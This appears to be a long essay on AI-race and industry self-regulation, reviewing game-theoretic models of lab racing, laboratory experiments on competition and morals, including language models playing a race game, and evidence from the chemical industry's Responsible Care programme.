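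This common rule nearly halts capability research, limiting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. The labs eventually finish only because their computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay them by no more than a year would leave a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe. Even the strict version serves only the labs' joint interest. Gan's calculation leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would miss while waiting for better AI.

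The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result. The model can therefore show how strong the incentive must be if labs race this fast, and how much different rules would change the outcome, but it can't show that labs will race this fast.

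If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The case for any delay also depends on safety researchers using the time. If they learned nothing, even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

One of Gan's variations comes close to testing Plant's counterclaim. In it, each lab counts in full the hazard that its own research adds, but still competes for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, which is about 61 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The labs still go too fast because taking the prize from a rival benefits the winner but not the group. Labs that didn't care who won would choose the pace that the common rule sets, but only if all three felt that way.

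More competitors generally raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the probability is 75 per cent with three labs, 53 per cent with two and 81 per cent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a similar effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Past a critical market size, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In these models, a costly rule could therefore reduce the danger by driving out small companies, an effect that is normally an argument against regulation.

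### What one careful company can achieve

A careful company in a race might slow down alone. Gan calculated what would happen if one of the three labs slowed down and its rivals then chose their best responses.

| The careful lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
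| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops its research on its own achieves only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Its rivals slow down a little but still arrive about four years earlier. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. With a research share of 10 per cent, its chance is only about 20 per cent. This is another form of the selection claim, since the careful lab loses the lead and its rivals remain dangerous.

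The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's business, rivals react to a modest slowdown by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits from September 2026 that doesn't limit how fast companies move. Audits without such a limit may make a lab spend more on safety, but the lab still gains as much as before from arriving early.

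If audits raised the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. That is slightly better than the result when one lab nearly halts. Combining the same safety share with the common rule on speed lowers the probability to the 4.1 per cent mentioned above. When Gan assumed instead that safety research became more productive, the labs cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement by going faster.

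If a common rule required every lab to publish its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow down without any direct limit on their speed. This would work only if the labs published everything immediately, and foreign rivals would get the findings too.

### When companies hold back on their own

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it, but real companies watch one another and can change pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger until a firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and then both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

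The simplest case has a constant hazard λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current profit is then worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β but may end in disaster, so a unit is worth 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing when

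λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Below this threshold, restraint can't last, because either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does. Above a higher threshold, (1 − *g*)α, the firms can't settle into permanent racing, because one of them would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Between the two thresholds, either racing or restraint can last. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.

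Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather hold back, but each will do so only if it expects the other to do the same, because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives away the lead. A public agreement might be enough here, even without fines, because a firm that expects its rival to keep the agreement has no reason to break it. Below 0.5, an agreement without penalties would fail.

A hazard below the lower threshold may still be large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms care only about their own lost profits, and noted that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. This supports Plant, since such concern would widen the range in which companies need no regulator. But if a disaster harmed outsiders and not the firms' profits, selfish firms would act as if λ were 0 and always race.

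Secrecy also makes restraint harder. In a version of the model where progress stays hidden for some time, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Between the two thresholds, restraint may then last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal research.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) compared penalties for all unsafe work with penalties only for broken promises. In their model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they lose everything they have gained in a disaster.

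When costs are small compared with the prize, two unsafe developers earn about *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time as two safe ones. Safety is therefore better for developers as a group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying favours safe developers only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer usually beats a safe one to the prize. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, developers take risks even though they would all do better if nobody did.

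A penalty for all unsafe work can correct this, but one that is effective and easy to impose also discourages risk-taking when the risk is below 33 per cent, where developers as a group gain from it. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only work that is too risky, but Han and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure a new technology's risk early enough.

Their alternative lets two developers promise each other to work safely. If one breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution can penalise it. A developer who refuses to promise faces no penalty, but the other one then takes risks as well, so refusing brings no advantage. In the simulations, this arrangement worked well at every level of risk. Honest risk-takers became common where the risk was low, and safe developers where it was high. When penalties took a lot of resources to impose and did little damage,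 some developers promised safety and cheated.

This supports self-policing less than the word "voluntary" suggests, because developers choose whether to promise but somebody can punish them for breaking the promise. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the developers. If each disaster did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth, the risk below which unsafe work is a net benefit to everyone taken together would fall from 33 to about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 33 per cent, the arrangement would allow unsafe work by developers who honestly refused to promise, even though that work would do more harm than good.

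### How a weak standard can make products less safe

Many AI products pass through two companies. An upstream firm trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a specific use, such as medical screening. A regulator can set a safety floor for either firm or for both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed that a floor for the downstream firm alone can leave the final product less safe than no floor would.

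In the simplest version of their model, the upstream firm brings the product to a safety level *x*, and the downstream firm then raises it to *y*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* times *y*. Each firm's cost is a constant times the square of the safety it adds. If *r* is 4, both cost constants are 1 and the firms split revenue equally, their profits are

upstream: 2*y* − *x*²

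downstream: 2*y* − (*y* − *x*)².

Without a rule, the downstream firm adds 1 unit of safety, because beyond that another unit would cost more than the 2 it earns. The upstream firm expects *y* to be *x* + 1, so its profit is 2*x* + 2 − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 1. Final safety is then 2, and each firm's profit is 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 1.6, which the product already exceeds. The upstream firm can now stop investing and leave the work to the downstream firm. The downstream firm adds 1.6 units by itself and earns 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, which is better than leaving the market and earning nothing. The upstream firm earns 3.2 at no cost, up from 3 before the rule. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

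The effect depends on where the regulator sets the floor. The upstream firm earns twice the floor if it invests nothing, so it gains from doing this only if the floor is above 1.5. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A floor above 2 makes the product safer, but the upstream firm invests only enough to keep the downstream firm in business, and the downstream firm earns nothing.

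| Upstream floor | Downstream floor | Upstream firm's investment | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With floors of 1.2 upstream and 2.4 downstream, the product is safer and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. They could not have reached this result through a promise alone. If the upstream firm had invested 1.2 and trusted the downstream firm to add another 1.2, the downstream firm would have added only 1. The downstream firm would then have earned 3.4, and the upstream firm only 2.96. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

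In this example, the firms would benefit from much stricter floors. Floors of 2 and 4 double the product's safety and give each firm a profit of 4, the most they can each earn if their profits are equal. The firms are no worse off than without a rule until the floors reach 3 and 6. Without a rule, they invest too little because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue.

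The numbers are invented, but Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this form some weak downstream floor backfires, as long as both firms get part of the revenue. Such a floor can also backfire when the firms renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. In a larger example with three downstream firms, which also invested in performance, a downstream floor made two of the three products less safe.

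*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) came to a different conclusion. It modelled one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms, which lose money when the AI gives bad advice or offends customers. In this model, a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies upstream or downstream, and weak rules don't backfire. However, strict rules cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

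Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of payment may also contribute. In the example above, the upstream firm gets half of the revenue even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, so it can expect a smaller fee if it leaves the work to its customers. A regulator who wants to know whether a downstream floor will backfire could therefore start by looking at how AI companies charge for their models. However, Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, not catastrophes.

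### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about who suffers from a disaster. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins every competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same assumption and contrasts it with an ordinary externality. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which only the winner bears the risk. None of these models gives much weight to people outside the companies.

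Self-restraint is therefore more plausible for some harms than for others. A company has a selfish reason to avoid losing control of an AI that could destroy everything, including the company, but much less reason to prevent a biased system from harming people who are not its customers. The case for regulation based on companies' self-interest is weakest for dangers they recognise and share equally, while outsiders need regulation most for harms that don't reduce companies' profits.

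The danger that a weak safety standard will backfire is greatest where the market already provides some protection. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum standard for the downstream firm can reduce safety only if the upstream firm would otherwise have invested in safety, which it does because customers pay for it. If customers cared nothing about a harm, neither firm would spend anything to prevent it, so a minimum standard could only help.

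The effect of knowing a rival's progress also differs between the models. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close takes more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so a firm has less to gain by speeding up if it knows its rival will notice. Publishing each company's progress could therefore help or harm, depending on whether companies can still change course when they see the figures.

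The models also differ on what makes AI safe. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, safety takes resources that a firm could have spent on speed, so a regulator could do some good by requiring firms to spend more on safety. In Gan's model, safety also takes time, and extra spending achieves much less while the race continues. A standard that sets only a minimum safety budget would be suitable if money is the main constraint, but if researchers need years to understand each generation of AI, the standard has to limit speed.

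Gan's model assumes that labs obey the common rule. At the slow pace the rule sets, one more month of delay reduces hazard by only 0.25 per cent, while a lab acting alone would accept the delay only if it reduced hazard by 8.25 per cent. A lab that sped up in secret would also improve its chance of winning the prize. Such a rule would therefore need inspectors who could see how labs use their computing power, and penalties that outweigh the value of a lead. It would also have to cover foreign labs, which could otherwise take the lead the others gave up.

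## Laboratory experiments on markets, races and rules

Shleifer expected competition to weaken people's conscience, and in the race models it leads them to take risks. Experimenters have tested both ideas by paying volunteers to make choices with real consequences.

### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a mouse die. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would have died without the study, and the researchers bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

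Another 72 people bargained in pairs. Each seller had charge of a mouse, and if the pair agreed on how to divide €20, they kept the money and the mouse died. Among these sellers, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less. In a third version, nine sellers faced seven buyers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported that 76 per cent of participants were then willing to trade, and that the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10. When the choice was not a moral one, Falk and Szech found only small differences between deciding alone and trading.

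Sellers in the third version also have an excuse. If the other eight are all willing to sell, seven mice die whatever the ninth does, so the ninth loses money by refusing and saves no mice. An AI company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway can reason the same way.

Other economists soon disputed the result. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called Falk and Szech's claim unfounded and argued that their data supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reported new data and pointed out that the people who decided alone had done so once, while the pairs had bargained for ten rounds. The difference might therefore come from repetition rather than the market.

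To separate the two, they ran an experiment with and without bargaining, and with one round and with ten. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In all, 404 people made decisions. The table gives the percentage who would accept 10 francs or less. For the ten-round versions, it uses either each person's lowest price or their median price.

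| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Bargaining made no significant difference in any of these comparisons, but repetition did. Part of its effect comes from the counting method, because someone with ten chances counts as willing after giving in once. Using the median price instead shrinks the increase for people deciding alone from 28 percentage points to 16.

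About 60 per cent of the people who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir tentatively suggest that a generous choice in one round can make a selfish one in another seem justified. They don't conclude that markets are harmless, and their experiment can't explain what happened when nine sellers competed, because their participants bargained with only one person at a time.

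The effect of repetition is a problem for self-policing whether or not competition adds to it. An organisation has to choose whether to be careful on every project, and it may treat its earlier good conduct as a reason to relax.

### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market closer to the funding example. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently avoided the harmful product, and consumers paid more for the responsible one. This behaviour largely held when more sellers competed and when consumers had less information.

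Careless firms didn't take over this market, because enough customers behaved as Plant expects donors to. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later repetition, which succeeded and also found that people were only slightly less willing to avoid a harm when it was spread over many victims rather than concentrated on a few. That is encouraging for self-policing, since many spillovers do a little harm to a lot of people.

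Bartling, Weber and Yao also found that consumers in the market showed less concern for others than people making a comparable choice on their own. When the researchers ran the market in China, harmful production was considerably more common than in Switzerland, although participants in the two countries cared about others to a similar degree outside the market. How much people care about others outside the market is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm they will do when they trade.

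### Forty-five versions of one question

These experiments define markets and morals differently, so their results may depend on the design. To measure how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each.

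Twenty-three teams measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations or generosity. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers knew how many puzzles each person had solved, so they could measure lying.

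On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). If behaviour is normally distributed, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Four designs produced clear evidence that competition did harm, and one that it helped. The evidence for any average effect was weak among the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly.

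A single experiment, whether with mice or leprosy patients, is therefore a poor guide to competition in general. Huber and colleagues calculated that a design drawn at random from their 45 could be expected to give anything from a fairly large harmful effect (0.48 standard deviations) to a moderate beneficial one (0.31).

A participant's moral behaviour affected the chance of winning in 26 of the designs, as the selection claim assumes, but not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of designs, although they had too few designs to detect a modest one.

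The selection claim could be true even if competition had no effect on anyone's conscience, as it is in the funding example. Huber and colleagues measured whether competition changes people. Their experiment didn't test selection, because participants couldn't grow at a rival's expense from year to year or drive anyone out of business.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested competitive pressure more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and told them that they represented rival companies in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

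In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

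Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced half the maximum risk.

The expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length that these rules imply, show why the game is tempting.

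| How the players behave | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 points each | 59 points each | 59 points each |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 points each | 27 points each | 7 points each |
| One chooses Unsafe once, the other always chooses Safe | 109 points for the first | 103 points for the first | 99 points for the first |

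At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better by staying safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once while the rival chooses Safe gains a lead of half a step, which is enough to win the whole prize, and the rival who stays safe is left with about 9 points.

Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and in the group with a maximum of 90 per cent. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either. In a plan registered before they collected data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher maximum risk and that attitude to risk would influence how often people chose Unsafe.

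The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is weak evidence that risk matters, because the groups took part at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

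Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. After choosing Safe, a player had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a different analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race, the effect was less than half as large and just short of statistical significance.

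The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The result wasn't significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves also put players in the lead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

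Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment tests competitive pressure, not whether people care about harming others. It suggests that danger to themselves doesn't always keep people careful when one risky move can win everything. That counts against relying on companies' self-interest, even for dangers that would ruin them. However, the game doesn't include a disaster that ruins every competitor, which is what the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh address.

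### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Fernández Domingos, Han and researchers in Vietnam repeated the race with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

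People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. Some models also reacted much more strongly to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. By the calculation above, two players who wanted to maximise their joint earnings would do the same.

Whoever writes an AI player's instructions can make it careful or reckless, at least in this game. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using six versions that ranged from most cautious to boldest. Switching from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

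The seven models may not have tracked the race correctly. The researchers tested a smaller model outside the seven, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Until somebody runs the same test on the seven models, their choices are poor evidence about strategy. Those choices are also no substitute for evidence about how companies behave.

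### Penalties that people choose

None of the experiments so far included an enforced rule. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose whether to have one. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups. Members of either group could pay into a common fund, which grew and was then shared equally, so each person did best by paying nothing while others paid. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

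At first only about a third of participants chose the group with punishment, and contributing little to the fund was profitable, as the selection claim predicts for carelessness. Contributions in the group without punishment then collapsed, and its members left. By the end nearly everyone was in the group with punishment and contributing almost everything they had.

This is good evidence that people who dislike rules may come to prefer them after seeing what happens without them. It is weaker evidence for a regulator, because the members punished each other and had a direct reason to, since every member who contributed nothing left less for the others. When an AI company or a charity harms outsiders, its competitors lose nothing, so they have no similar reason to spend money on punishing it.

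People can also influence one another without penalties. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a 2024 experiment by Björn Bartling, Vanessa Valero, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao indicated that public discussion can promote responsible behaviour in markets. The researchers cautioned that they had not considered differences in nationality and income, which may make agreement harder. Frontier developers in rival countries would have to agree despite at least the first of these differences.

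### Fines that weaken an obligation

A rule can also weaken the motives it is meant to support. The standard example is a field experiment. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups by parents at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3 at the time, for arriving at least ten minutes late.

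The number of late parents at those centres rose to about twice its original level, and stayed high when the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. In Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, but came to see the extra time as a service with a price, and removing the price did not restore the obligation.

The fine was small, and a much larger one would probably have made parents arrive on time. The danger is therefore greatest when a standard is too weak to deter people but still replaces their sense of responsibility. Laufer and colleagues found a similar danger in their model of AI products, where a weak rule led one firm to leave safety to another. In Haifa there was no second party to rely on, and parents who had been punctual became less so.

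Donors and customers might also become less vigilant once a rule exists. In the funding example, an expected penalty of 5 units removes careless organisations' advantage if funders count a quarter of the harm. But if funders assume that inspectors are dealing with the problem and count only an eighth, careless organisations keep an advantage of 5 units, the same as before the rule. The expected penalty would have to double to 10 units to remove it.

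In *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?* (2020), Danz, Engelmann and Kübler examined whether legal minimums have this effect on buyers. The day-care study can't settle the question, because the fine for lateness let parents buy extra time as often as they liked, whereas a regulator can shut down an organisation that keeps breaking a safety rule. Authorities can also present a standard as a duty rather than a charge, which may leave more of the original motive in place.

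### From volunteers to organisations

A participant in the AI race experiment gave up at most a few pounds by playing safely, while a frontier developer that slows down may give up billions and a charity may lose the grant that pays its staff. If people become less scrupulous when they have more money to lose, these experiments understate the problem.

Participants' anonymity, by contrast, may have made them less careful than an organisation would be. Nobody could refuse to deal with a participant who had let a mouse die the week before, or report them to a newspaper, whereas organisations have names, employees who can resign and donors who can leave. Huber and colleagues noted that their participants competed online against strangers, which could affect how much they cared about the result. Being watched may make an organisation more careful, but only about harms that people can see.

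Organisations also divide decisions among many people, so the person who weighs a risk may not be the one who sets the deadline. An experiment in which a lone volunteer chooses between two buttons can't reproduce this, and the volunteer has no board or lawyer who might object.

The experiments do little to test the blind-spot claim, but they show that being aware of a harm isn't enough to stop people causing it. Before relying on their leprosy experiment, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 other people how most participants would judge someone who took 20 francs and left the patient without the donation. Sixty-one expected disapproval. Yet 62 per cent of those who decided alone in the experiment were willing to leave the patient without the donation for some amount up to 20 francs.

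None of these researchers recruited people who had chosen to work for everyone's good, so Plant could object that effective altruists would do better. The closest comparison is with the participants who refused every sum on offer. In the leprosy experiment, 38 per cent of the people who decided alone refused every sum when they had a single choice. Among those who faced the choice ten times, only 21 per cent refused every sum in every round.

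## Industries that policed themselves and industries that were inspected

The American chemical industry, which adopted a voluntary code in 1989, offers the best-measured test of self-policing by companies. A government database recorded what each plant released, and many firms never signed up to the code, so researchers can compare participants with non-participants.

### A code without penalties

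In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

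Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each firm. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme required no outside check. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the code, partly because of antitrust law.

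Such a code might still work. Executives of leading firms could embarrass the laggards at meetings, and engineers could exchange methods. But King and Lenox warned that the code could also act as a "smoke screen". If every member has the same badge and nobody checks whether they follow the code, outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad firms. A common standard would then make competitors harder to compare, the opposite of what Nešić expected.

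King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

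Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, and more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

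The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990 only among firms outside the programme, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, the code did some good through its effect on non-members.

They also thought the founders' motive mattered. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. A trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what factories emit. EA organisations share a reputation too, so they face a similar temptation.

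### More pollution, fewer accidents

If firms that struggle to cut pollution join Responsible Care to learn how, the programme will look bad even if it is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are facts that affect whether a firm joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes.

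An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can study many such plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

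In the published study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version used a smaller sample and mostly found no difference, though some of its tests showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent in pollution per employee. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

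The Dow comparison assumes that what a firm learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana. If that assumption is wrong, the method makes membership look better than it is, so the error can't explain why members polluted more.

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 per cent. They counted workplace accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

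The raw accident rate was higher for members than for non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slide presentation of the study, gives rates of 1.59 and 1.12 accidents a year per 100 plants. They attribute the difference to members tending to own more dangerous plants. They estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, and that the programme reduced this to 1.32.

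Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69 per cent estimate is likely too high. It implies that members' plants would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The estimate was also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found that members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this is a reduction of about 30 per cent.

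Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what firms stood to gain. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, and workers will help because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the database were unregulated, so a firm that released less of them might save nothing.

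On this reading, a voluntary code can help a firm correct a problem it has overlooked if the problem harms the firm itself. Executives who have to sign a safety report every year start asking about safety. The code did nothing for neighbours exposed to the emissions, because paying attention to emissions did not make cutting them profitable. Most of the harms that worry critics of AI companies and charities fall on outsiders, as pollution does.

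In 2002, the chemical industry responded to the research by pointing to a "modernized management system" that had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). It required third-party certification from 2005. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise, and that successful programmes tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks.

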